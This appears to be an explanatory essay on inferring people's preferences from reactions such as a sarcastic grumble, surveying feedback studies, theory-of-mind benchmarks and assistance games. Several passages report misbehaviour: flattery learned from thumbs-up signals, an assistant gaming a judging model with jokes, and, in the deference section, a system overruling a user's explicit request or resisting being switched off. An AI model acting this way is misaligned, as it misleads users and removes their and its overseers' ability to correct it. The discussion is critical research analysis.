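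This work makes it reasonable to suppose that Nora grumbles by habit or for effect, but it does not show how often people complain about things they like. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people complain about in company with what they report in private. A complaint to Nora's assistant is somewhat more likely to be a request than a complaint to her fellow passengers, because the assistant made the booking and could reverse it, while the passengers can offer sympathy but cannot change the booking.

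### A machine that learned from onlookers' faces

Engineers can train machines on faces from situations whose outcomes are known, which gives machines one advantage over the people who rated the tennis players. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people while they watched a computer agent perform a task badly. They trained a neural network to estimate from the onlookers' faces how good or bad each event was, then used the network's estimates to teach the agent.

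The network could use recorded faces to rank the events in the task by their reward, and it used live faces to help the agent improve. It could also evaluate the movements of a robot handling objects, a task it had not been trained on. This was an early demonstration that machines can use the information in unprompted reactions.

Cui and colleagues did not have to assume that a smile means pleasure. If onlookers had smiled ruefully at every crash, the network could have learned that too. But it could learn what the reactions meant only because the researchers had set the task and knew which events were good. For Nora, the nearest equivalent would be her reactions to trains she had booked herself.

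### Praise and complaint in chat logs

Chatbot developers have an enormous supply of written reactions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, examines conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free service that people used for daily tasks. In 109 conversations, the researchers labelled every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither.

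Two people independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 when they chose between positive, negative and neither, and 0.60 when they also had to name the kind of negative feedback. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, so two careful readers can usually recognise a complaint. But nobody asked the users whether they had been dissatisfied. The negative category is also broad, because it includes rephrasing a request and asking for more detail, which a person may do without being annoyed.

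GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, did much worse. Given whole conversations to label, it found 36% of the feedback that the researchers had found, and 61% of the messages it labeled as feedback really were feedback. Newer models would presumably do better, but a company that used this one to measure dissatisfaction would have missed most of it.

In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. In the LMSYS conversations they were also of lower quality, and when the researchers read them, they found that many came from people trying to get around the model's safety rules. These users praised the model at least partly to encourage it to go on, much as someone might grumble to win sympathy. Their praise may still have accurately reflected their wish for more harmful answers.

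The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to address users' complaints, and trained smaller models on the results. For comparison, they trained others on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote afresh from the original question. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, the models trained on rewritten answers did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, they did worse in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.66 to 31.80. One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

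*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the complaints are sound and that the problem is how researchers grade the answers. The researchers had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions and then write the user feedback, so that the feedback was about a real fault. For example, one error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations.

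| | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A third model then compared the revised answers in pairs, without access to the feedback, and often chose the wrong one. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judging model chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The remaining cases include ties as well as choices of the faulty answer.

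Liu, Zhang and Choi had found something similar when they used an automatic scorer to compare rewritten answers with fresh ones for the LMSYS conversations. The rewritten answers won 19% of the time when the scorer was not given the user's complaint and 48% when it was. Hiding the complaint clearly biased the comparison. But the rewritten answers still won less than half the time when the complaint was included, so biased grading may not explain all the disappointing results.

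The figures for real conversations are also less certain than the table suggests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to grade whether each revision had dealt with the feedback, and checked a sample by hand. People and the grading model agreed well about the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly about the real conversations (kappa 0.24). Also, a revision counted as successful if it did what the feedback asked, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the feedback.

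Before running any of these tests, the researchers removed feedback that expressed only a personal wish, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They kept the 47.9% of the real feedback that a model judged to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. This step matters most for Nora's case because it would have removed her remark about her alarm. The study is good evidence that complaints help a system find its errors, but it did not test whether complaints reveal what a particular person prefers.

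### An update that users liked in trials

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 had seemed to please users in trials before its release. In such trials, OpenAI records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people choose, and how much they use the model. The company's automatic tests had generally looked favourable too. According to OpenAI, some expert staff who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease.

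OpenAI finished releasing the update to all users on a Friday. By Sunday, after monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. User feedback, which had helped justify the update, also helped reveal the problem. By then more people had tried the model, and they could use it for whatever they liked, so the company may have been seeing reactions that the trial was too small or too narrow to produce.

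OpenAI gave another explanation in its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It said it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may really have enjoyed it but still not want an assistant that flatters her every day, just as Nora could enjoy one late morning without wanting to give up early trains.

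The withdrawal is weaker evidence about what users wanted than it first appears, because OpenAI itself judged the update a mistake and did not publish figures on how many people disliked it. OpenAI also said in its announcement that one default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Some of them probably preferred the flattering version, and their approval would have accurately reflected what they wanted. To find out how many did, OpenAI would have had to let the same people use both versions for several weeks and then ask them which one they wanted to keep.

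## Which added assumptions would settle the reading, and whether language models supply them

Asking people which version of ChatGPT they would keep after several weeks of use assumes that, in judging what they want, an answer based on long experience counts for more than a thumbs-up given on the spot. Most people would accept this assumption, though no record of clicks and answers could show that it is true.

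Armstrong's October 2017 essay *Normative assumptions* describes a normative assumption as one that favours one pair of planner and reward function over another that produces the same policy. Since no observation could favour either pair, he regards these assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, not as a way of discovering it.

*Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. The first, whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, has an answer even if nobody ever learns it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match in which Diego Maradona scored for Argentina with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. People already know all the relevant facts, and the answer depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to the rules. Someone who thinks Nora's preference is more like the teapot question can reject Armstrong's view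 of it, but still needs an assumption to infer her preference from her behaviour.

### Regret as the sign of a mistake

People often think they have made a mistake because they regret what they did. Armstrong's first candidate is accordingly that regret reveals what a person wants. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, then says whether she is happy with it. She says she is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. Her reward function has four weights:

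- α for getting the sword rather than the iPhone
- β for saying "I'm happy" rather than "I'm unhappy", whatever she got
- γ for saying "I'm happy" if she got the sword
- δ for saying "I'm happy" if she got the iPhone

If she is fully rational, then β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. If she is fully anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. She did not choose the gift, so her words show only what she likes to say, and neither case restricts α. The regret assumption adds that α ≥ 0, so she wants the sword at least as much as the iPhone.

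She could still be anti-rational, in which case she wants the sword, wants to lie about wanting it, and fails to lie. To rule this out, the observer could let her influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword, she can't be anti-rational about everything, since an anti-rational person who wanted it would try to avoid it. She might pursue gifts sensibly and fail only at lying, but that requires a more complicated planner. Simplicity therefore begins to favour the ordinary reading once the regret assumption is added, though it doesn't help without that assumption.

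Nora's grumble at the notice doesn't express regret about anything she has done. An example of regret would be her muttering "why didn't I change it back?" on the platform. Under this assumption, that remark would mark leaving the booking alone as a mistake and support the reading that she dislikes the train but couldn't face the nuisance of changing the booking.

The assumption fails when Nora has another reason to express regret. Armstrong gives the example of someone thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present. Nora might express regret to please a colleague who hates early trains. Developers could list exceptions, but each one makes the assumption more complicated. Without a good account of when regret is sincere, they can no longer use simplicity to separate preferences from noise. Luck can also mislead an observer. If the seven o'clock train breaks down outside the station,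 Nora may regret a choice that was sensible when she made it.

People also differ in how readily they feel regret. A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagines someone with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice. A commenter on another post, *deconfusing regret*, reports no longer feeling regret. Neither person's regret, or lack of it, would show which train they wanted.

*Choice begets regret*, which describes itself as speculative, argues that having more options predictably leads to more regret, even when it leaves people better off. A farmer's child with no chance of becoming a lawyer has no reason to feel bad about not being one. The one-tap button that would help the assistant test Nora's preference would also give her something to regret. Armstrong warns that regret needs other assumptions to balance it. An assistant that tried only to minimise Nora's regret might stop telling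 her about the nine o'clock train.

### Answers on a Sunday afternoon

The assistant could wait until Nora is rested and then ask her. Suppose she says on Sunday that she would rather get up early than arrive flustered, and that nobody should pay attention to what she says at bedtime. If considered answers count for more than reactions, she wants the early train and her grumble is only about having to get up early.

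In a second essay, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong examines the broader idea of trusting what people say about their values and about the reliability of their own statements. But people lie and are biased in both kinds of statement. Someone who says "I am not racist" may add, just as unreliably, that the statement was true. A database of known lies does not solve this, because people have to label the lies. If other people do the labelling, their biases determine which of the speaker's statements are trusted.

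Considered answers fail if Nora says "it's fine" because she hates to make a fuss. She would say the same on Sunday, and if the assistant asked whether she really meant it, she would say yes. Her sister might know better, but then the assistant would be trusting the sister's judgement. In another version of the example, Nora might answer on Sunday as the punctual person she would like to be, when no alarm is set for the next morning.

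A commenter on a later essay by Armstrong proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. A preference should affect both, but some biases affect one more than the other. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in what they say they prefer. If Nora approves of early trains on Sunday and cancels them late on Thursday night, bias may explain the difference. The comparison could reduce the number of examples developers have to label, but they would still have to decide which response is biased. It would also miss a trait that affects both responses, such as Nora's dislike of fuss.

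### The price of a chocolate bar

Armstrong suggests that rationality is largely a theory of what shouldn't matter. People don't consider it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. *Three anchorings* considers three influences on what people will pay for chocolates: a random number they just heard, the vendor's rudeness, and the taste. Each changes the price, but Armstrong expects nearly everyone to call the first a bias and the third a preference, and to disagree about the second. He did not run the experiment, but his predictions seem plausible.

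His model in *anchoring vs taste a model* shows that this classification can depend on how a person thinks even when her choices are the same. An agent watches one of two film scenes and then says how much it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In the price scene, someone spins a wheel that gives a price of either £0.01 or £100. In the nut scene, someone eats the bar, which may or may not contain nuts. The agent offers £1 after the low price or the bar without nuts, and £3 after the high price or the bar with nuts.

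Inside the agent, a modeller decides which question to ask and an assessor replies with a price. The assessor has seen the film as well, so the film can affect its reply even when the modeller does not mention it. Armstrong describes two agents that make exactly the same offers:

| | Question after the price scene | Question after the nut scene |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like agent | What is a bar of chocolate worth? | What is it worth, given whether it has nuts? |
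| Reversed agent | What is it worth, given the number on the wheel? | What is a bar of chocolate worth? |

He then adds the normative assumption that anything the modeller leaves out of its question is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. In the human-like agent, the number on the wheel is therefore a source of bias and the nuts are a matter of preference. These roles are swapped in the reversed agent.

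Nora could keep whichever train is already booked for either of two reasons. She may ask herself which train she wants, and the booking influences her answer without her noticing. Or she may ask herself which train she wants given that one is already booked, because she likes to leave arrangements alone. Under Armstrong's assumption, the booking is a source of bias in the first case and part of her preference in the second.

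To apply the assumption, an observer has to see inside Nora's thinking and know what each part of it means. The assumption also gives a doubtful answer when something affects her choice without entering her thoughts. She might accept early trains when the notice is polite and reject them when it is curt, without realising that the wording makes a difference. If she found out, she might be embarrassed, or she might say that she does care how the assistant speaks to her.

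### Correcting a system that looks for clickbait

Developers often supply normative assumptions without noticing. Armstrong imagines engineers at a social media company who want to show users less clickbait. They choose some examples, train a neural network on how people engage with them, label the new candidates it finds, retrain it, and check the results. They would follow much the same steps to teach a network to recognise dogs.

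But whether a photograph shows a dog is usually clear, whereas clickbait is roughly something people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see. Clicks show only what people are likely to click on. To decide what users really want to see, the engineers rely on their own judgment, both when they label examples and when they correct what look like obvious errors.

The engineers behind Nora's assistant could do the same. Suppose one of them finds "great, up at six again" labelled as praise and relabels it as a complaint. The engineer is probably right about the tone. But if the new label reduces the reward for booking early trains, the assistant is also trained as if Nora hadn't wanted the train.

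Armstrong doesn't think engineers should stop making such judgements. Their assumptions about people mostly resemble their users', and relying on those assumptions may be the only practical method for now. He wants engineers to recognise that they are making assumptions so they can look for cases where users would disagree. An engineer who starts work at ten, for example, may find it hard to believe that anyone wants a six o'clock alarm. Armstrong also expects these assumptions to work badly in unfamiliar situations, where engineers will need to add more.

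The company could rely less on the engineers by asking users a week later which posts they wish they hadn't seen. That would be an improvement, but the company would then be relying on users' regret and considered answers.

### Why people agree about one another

Armstrong's most general candidate assumption is that people's ordinary interpretations of each other can be trusted. He argues that natural selection tends to reuse what already works, so people judge others with much the same mental machinery and tend to use it on themselves too. This would explain why most people agree that someone is angry, or that drink has impaired his judgement, and why he often agrees. Armstrong would not call the reversed chocolate buyer human, because its way of thinking doesn't fit how people understand human motives.

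*Figuring out what Alice wants* concludes that inferring preferences is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Developers could extract the assumptions people already use instead of working out the right ones from first principles. They could then apply these assumptions to anybody, whereas Nora's preferences are a poor guide to her colleagues'.

A critic in the discussion replied that people's methods of interpretation are no easier to identify than their preferences, since developers would have to infer them from behaviour too. Armstrong agreed that they are no easier, but thought evidence from inside the brain could help with both. The critic doubted that neuroscience could help soon.

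Even if developers could extract a shared method, they would need to know how widely people share it. Americans and Indians explain some of the same behaviour differently, as Armstrong and Mindermann noted. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower kind of shared background among social media users in the United States. They collected 729 posts from 123 authors, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using a list of 28 labels. Three readers who matched the author's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed from the author in at least two of these.

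Li and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well readers' labels matched authors' labels. The score is 1 when a reader chooses exactly the labels the author chose. Readers who shared the author's background scored 0.32 on average, and the others scored 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores were low, partly because 28 labels require fine distinctions, such as between annoyance and disappointment. Readers would surely agree with authors more often about whether a post was happy or unhappy. Still, Armstrong's obvious cases of anger and drunkenness make agreement look easier than it often is.

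Shared age, gender and race are also a poor substitute for knowing someone well. Nora's sister knows whether Nora usually acts on her complaints, so she should have the greatest advantage over other readers where ordinary human understanding leaves several possibilities open. But closeness could also mislead her. If she decided at fifteen that Nora hates mornings, she may hear dislike in every remark about an alarm.

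A harder problem is that people can misread themselves. If Nora and her sister use the same machinery to interpret the grumble, they may agree because they make the same mistake. The choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. The critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects on similar grounds to any AI system that would act on someone's current view of a person's values, since that view may rest on bad information or confused philosophy. Ordinary interpretation can be a good starting point, but it doesn't define what Nora wants.

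### Motives learned from human writing

Language models may already have learned many of these assumptions. People often write about what other people want, and a model that learns to predict their writing also learns how they connect behaviour with motives. Armstrong tested this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He told it that Kasparov had made a poor queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was yes. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

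The model attributed different motives to the same move depending on the context, as a person would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the added assumptions came from human writing. But the test is weak evidence of the model's skill, because Armstrong used only a few prompts, and this one mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter.

A commenter got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but varied and unhelpful ones from the original version. The commenter attributed the difference to the feedback. If that is right, training on human text was not enough by itself, and OpenAI's choices about the feedback helped determine which assumptions the model used. The clickbait problem could therefore return in a less visible form.

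Another commenter doubted that people write down their goals often or accurately enough for a model to learn to infer them directly. The commenter suggested having the model predict behaviour from goals, then looking for the goals that best predict what a person did. Nora's assistant could ask a language model how likely a woman who was glad about an early train would be to say "great, up at six again". This would give it the probabilities it needs for a signal model, though several goals might still predict the remark equally well.

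### How closely models match people

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) have since tested language models much more systematically. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, they wrote 1,280 questions about short scenarios and put them to 567 people and three models of the time. In one scenario, a student named Amy hears which of two colleges has accepted her. The reader learns how she feels about it and is asked which college she wanted.

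On questions about what a person wanted, individual participants agreed with the majority of the others 86.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 88.6% of the time when it reasoned step by step first and 71.1% when it didn't. The models did worse on some other questions. When asked whether the person felt safe, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority 60.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% for individual participants.

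The experiment also gives some support for learning assumptions from people rather than deriving them from theory. In one set of scenarios, the researchers used psychological theory to predict which emotion people would choose. Participants agreed with the prediction 41.5% of the time, but agreed with each other 69.4% of the time. However, the questions about wants were much easier than Nora's case. Amy has two possible preferences and the story states how she feels, while the assistant has to infer both Nora's feeling and her preference from one sarcastic remark.

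Li and colleagues avoided the second of these simplifications by using real posts. Five models from 2023 and 2024 scored 0.40 on average, higher than either group of human readers. The models did better because they named more emotions and so found 50% of the ones the posts' writers had chosen, whereas readers who shared the writer's background found 29%. When they named an emotion, the models and these readers were both right 38% of the time.

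*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 personal stories from people in the United States and Britain. Each story's writer reported their own emotions and appraisals, meaning their judgements about the event, such as how much it mattered and who was responsible. Five other people then read each of 500 stories and tried to infer the writer's emotions and appraisals.

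| | Human readers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Negative emotions, average F1 per story | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotions, average F1 per story | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

Both models were better than the human readers at identifying negative emotions and worse at identifying positive ones. However, Claude slightly outperformed the readers on positive emotions when Sun and colleagues pooled the labels from all the stories. The models often missed particular positive emotions, including hope and gratitude. If the same is true of Nora's assistant, it may recognise her annoyance at the alarm but overlook her satisfaction at arriving early. At least 227 of the 1,000 people reported a similar mix of positive and negative emotions.

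The models also had the most difficulty with appraisals of control, responsibility and certainty. An assistant would need to understand the first two to recognise that Nora minds that it decided for her. Having the models write out their reasoning about the person's appraisals made most of their predictions worse. Giving GPT-5.2 its own written reasoning lowered its score for negative emotions by 0.103. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to exaggerate emotions in this reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning helped, perhaps because their scenarios stated the important facts, while the real stories left more unstated.

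To interpret Nora correctly, a model may also need to track what she knows. It could understand irony well enough, since *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 did better than people on tests of irony. But the same review describes how small changes to a story can make models fail standard tests of what a character believes. One such change is putting the contents of a bag in plain view, which should change what the character believes is inside.

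According to *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), most leading models did little better than chance at tracking what characters knew and predicting what they would do next. An assistant with this weakness could miss the possibility that Nora has the timetable wrong. The problem may be shrinking. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models older than GPT-5 that did not reason before answering failed every task, but the researchers do not claim that such models are inherently incapable of passing. Their experiment tested knowledge and belief, and left desires and emotions for later work.

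*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, predicted people's actions reasonably well from their beliefs and desires, but the mental states it inferred from actions were inconsistent with those predictions. Asking such a model how a pleased Nora would behave could therefore lead to a different reading than asking it directly what she wants.

### When people disagree about the grumble

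Gandhi and colleagues counted a model as correct if it chose the majority's answer. This is a sensible test of whether it has learned the usual human interpretation, but a model could get a perfect score and still be wrong about everyone the majority misunderstands. Suppose 70 of 100 people who hear Nora's remark think she dislikes the train, and the other 30 think she grumbles by habit. The chance that she dislikes it need not be 70%, because all 100 listeners could be relying on the same misleading tone, just as the people who rated the tennis players agreed about faces without being able to tell who had won.

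A model's answers might at least reflect people's disagreement about a remark. Gandhi and colleagues took 20 answers from each model and found that their spread resembled the spread of human answers more closely than chance would predict. Sun and colleagues tested whether models' judgements varied most where human readers disagreed, and their results were less encouraging. With repeated sampling, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they ran this test only on the four smaller, open models, so it does not show how well GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do.

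It also matters why people disagree. Two people may interpret Nora's remark differently because only one of them knows that she books early trains herself, and telling the other would probably lead them to agree. But people who disagree about the rude chocolate vendor may know all the same facts and differ about whether rudeness should affect the price. Similarly, two of Nora's friends might both know that she always keeps the default train but disagree about whether her liking for settled arrangements is part of what she wants. A language model can describe both opinions, but choosing between them would require another normative assumption.

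### From a correct answer to a booking

A model that interprets Nora correctly when asked may still not use that interpretation when it books her train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for this kind of failure. The model may lack the ability and have reached the right answer some other way, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may represent the person's beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model could answer questions about mental states correctly by matching them to similar examples in its training data.

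Researchers have found representations of other people's beliefs inside language models. This is evidence against a complete lack of ability, but it doesn't show that the models use these representations when they act. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes altering the representations while a model plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, in which players must consider what others know without being asked to. If the model's moves changed as expected, the representations would be guiding its actions. A simpler test for Nora's assistant would be to ask one copy what her remark meant, let another copy book her next train without asking, and compare the answer with the booking.

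Training could also lead the assistant to undermine the interpretation it relies on. Armstrong worries that a system given a goal in words will tend to shift the meaning of those words towards something easier to achieve. A commenter replied that this could happen only if the system also controlled whatever interpreted the words. Armstrong answered that it could still manipulate or fool a separate interpreter. If developers rewarded Nora's assistant whenever a language model judged her reply to be contented, the assistant might learn to put a joke in every notice. Nora would reply cheerfully, the language model would correctly judge her to be amused, and the assistant would be rewarded whether or not she wanted the seven o'clock train.

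## What a system should do when several readings remain

The assistant has to decide what to do about Nora's booking even if it never works out what her grumble meant, because leaving her on the seven o'clock train is as much a decision as putting her back on the nine. It could act on the most likely reading, ask her, choose an option that is tolerable on every reading, or make its choice easy to undo. Its developers could also design it to aim for something other than her preference.

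### The cost of a wrong guess

The assistant that heard Nora, a plain speaker, grumble now puts the probability that she is pleased at 0.54. In this invented example, keeping the seven o'clock train is worth 10 to her if she is pleased with it and −20 if she is not. Going back to the nine o'clock train is worth 0 either way. Asking her a question subtracts 1, because questions annoy her.

She is more likely to be pleased than not, so an assistant that acts on the likeliest reading keeps the train. The expected value of doing so is

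0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 20 = −3.8

and it would do better to put her back on the nine. The likeliest reading is a poor guide here because a wrong guess costs twice as much as a right one gains. Keeping the train pays only if the probability that she is pleased is above two thirds.

If Nora answers questions truthfully, the assistant can ask and then keep the train only when she is pleased, which is worth 0.54 × 10 − 1 = 4.4. If her answers are right 80% of the time, there is a 0.432 chance that she is pleased and says so, and a 0.092 chance that she is displeased but says she is pleased. Asking is then worth 0.432 × 10 − 0.092 × 20 − 1, or about 1.5. At 60%, a "yes" raises the probability that she is pleased only to 0.64, which is still below the two thirds needed to justify keeping the train. Asking would then only annoy her, because the assistant should go back to the nine whatever she says.

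| Policy | Value if she is pleased | Value if she is displeased | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the seven o'clock | 10 | −20 | −3.8 |
| Go back to the nine o'clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, answers always right | 9 | −1 | 4.4 |
| Ask, answers right 80% of the time | 7 | −5 | 1.5 |
| Ask, answers right 60% of the time | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep it, with an undo button that she uses half the time when displeased | 10 | −10 | 0.8 |

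On these figures, her answers must be right about 70% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. But the direction of the errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose Nora always says so when she is pleased, but says "it's fine" half the time when she is not, because she hates to make a fuss. Her answers are then right 77% of the time, yet asking is worth −0.2, slightly less than going back to the nine without asking. Her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, so the assistant needs a signal model for "it's fine" just as it did for "great, up at six again".

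The undo button has the same weakness. If Nora answers questions truthfully, the button is better than asking her only if she would use it at least 89% of the time when displeased. It is worth nothing if she never undoes an arrangement. Its advantage is that she doesn't have to do anything when she is pleased.

Going back to the nine o'clock train is the safest choice because its value to Nora is never below 0, but an assistant that always made the safest choice would seldom help her. It would do better to look for another option. If a fast train at eight got her in early without a six o'clock alarm, and was worth 5 to her on either reading, it would be better than every option in the table, and the assistant would no longer need to know which reading was right.

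All of these calculations treat the 10 and the −20 as known. These numbers describe how strongly Nora would feel in each case, so the assistant has to infer them from her behaviour too, using the same normative assumptions.

Training on users' reactions may also discourage a system from asking clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer later. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so the model favoured flattery too. The developers do not train the chatbot directly on these predictions and use them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

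### A game in which only one player knows the aim

Asking is one of several policies in the table. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a setting, which researchers now call an assistance game, where a system has a reason to learn from a person and she has a reason to teach it. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which the human's reward function determines. Only the human knows that function, but both know how likely each candidate function was at the start. The robot aims to satisfy the human's wants rather than adopt them as its own, so if it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her some.

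In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52, so she very slightly favours paperclips, and that the robot began by thinking every value of θ equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she favours paperclips, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she hardly cares which it makes and produces 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

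Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not, in general, the best thing for her to do. Nora's grumble could be a lesson for the assistant, like the one paperclip and one staple. If she only just prefers the seven o'clock train to the nine, she might complain about the seven so that the assistant doesn't start booking the six. An assistant that took the complaint for a plain reaction would wrongly put her back on the nine.

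Researchers have since studied much larger versions of these games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work dealt with around ten possible reward functions or fewer, and it tackles a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. But the human in the game still knows her own objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption and treats it as critical to the problem. The assumption fits Nora if she is hiding her pleasure, but not if she has mixed feelings, because then she has no settled value of θ to teach.

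### When the system thinks it has learned enough

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to defer to the human, because she knows her own preferences and the robot is uncertain about them. Critics object that this reason disappears as the robot learns, which they call the problem of fully updated deference.

Even if Nora always answers truthfully, asking her is better than keeping her on the seven o'clock train without asking only if the probability that she is pleased is below 0.95. Suppose the assistant reaches 0.95 and stops asking, and one evening Nora says "put me back on the nine". The assistant estimates that she is four times as likely to say this if she is displeased with the train as if she is pleased with it but in a bad mood. The odds that she is pleased fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 0.83. That is still above two thirds, so the assistant keeps her on the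 seven o'clock train despite her request, because it still estimates that this is better for her.

The critics add that if a system expects to learn a person's preferences by watching her, and to serve them better than she can, it has a reason to keep her from switching it off in the meantime. Its present uncertainty then does not protect her.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the assistant would be right to refuse if its confidence were justified. If Nora's true reward function was among its initial candidates and it has reasoned properly from good evidence, overruling her gets her the train she wants. On this account, the problem is a bad list of candidates or a bad signal model, and deference is a side issue. This seems correct but not very reassuring. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the assistant can't find the right reward function by watching Nora without a normative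 assumption. If its developers chose a bad one, more watching may only make the assistant surer of the wrong answer, so that it discounts her protest when that protest matters most.

A real system will never be completely certain, but that doesn't help much. The assistant stopped asking while it still assigned a 5% chance to her being displeased.

### When there is nothing left to learn

So far we have assumed that Nora either is or isn't pleased, and that the assistant doesn't have enough evidence to tell which. If her preference is indeterminate, the table stays the same, but it is no longer clear what the 0.54 means.

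The philosopher Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, illustrates the difference with a machine called the Cabinet, borrowed from Peter van Inwagen. Alpha, a man who cares only about himself, is about to enter the machine. Someone named Omega will come out, so changed that it is indeterminate whether he is still Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays a small sum now, which Alpha would otherwise spend on a party.

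| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the broker | 100 | −100 |
| Have the party | 10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, paying would have an expected value of 0 and the party −40, so he should pay. When his survival is indeterminate, the figures in the table are the same, but Robert Williams finds "no recipe for aggregating the rankings of the two columns". No further fact makes either column true, so Alpha isn't ignorant of which one is.

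The two columns in Nora's table could also be two acceptable interpretations of her. The assistant can still give the first a weight of 0.54 and do the multiplication, and it will keep the train only if that weight is above two thirds. But no later observation could show that the weight was wrong. Whoever sets it has decided how much her satisfaction at arriving early should count against her dread of the alarm, which is a judgement about what matters in her life. Steiner similarly says in *Goodhart* that nobody has to combine several acceptable models of a person as if one of them were the true one.

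Alpha could adopt a policy of always refusing the broker, however large the prize. Robert Williams argues that Alpha would then be treating Omega as definitely someone else, and that by always accepting, Alpha would be treating him as definitely Alpha. Similarly, an assistant that always went back to the nine would be treating Nora as someone who definitely dislikes early trains. In the account Williams develops instead, a rational agent settles the matter arbitrarily, and that decision constrains the agent's later choices. He does not claim to have proved that this is the right response.

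The constraint matters to Nora because an assistant that tossed a new coin every week would make it hard for her to plan her evenings. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to this theory and denies that rationality includes any basic requirement linking what people do at different times. If she is right, the assistant isn't irrational to change its mind each week, though it still has a good practical reason not to.

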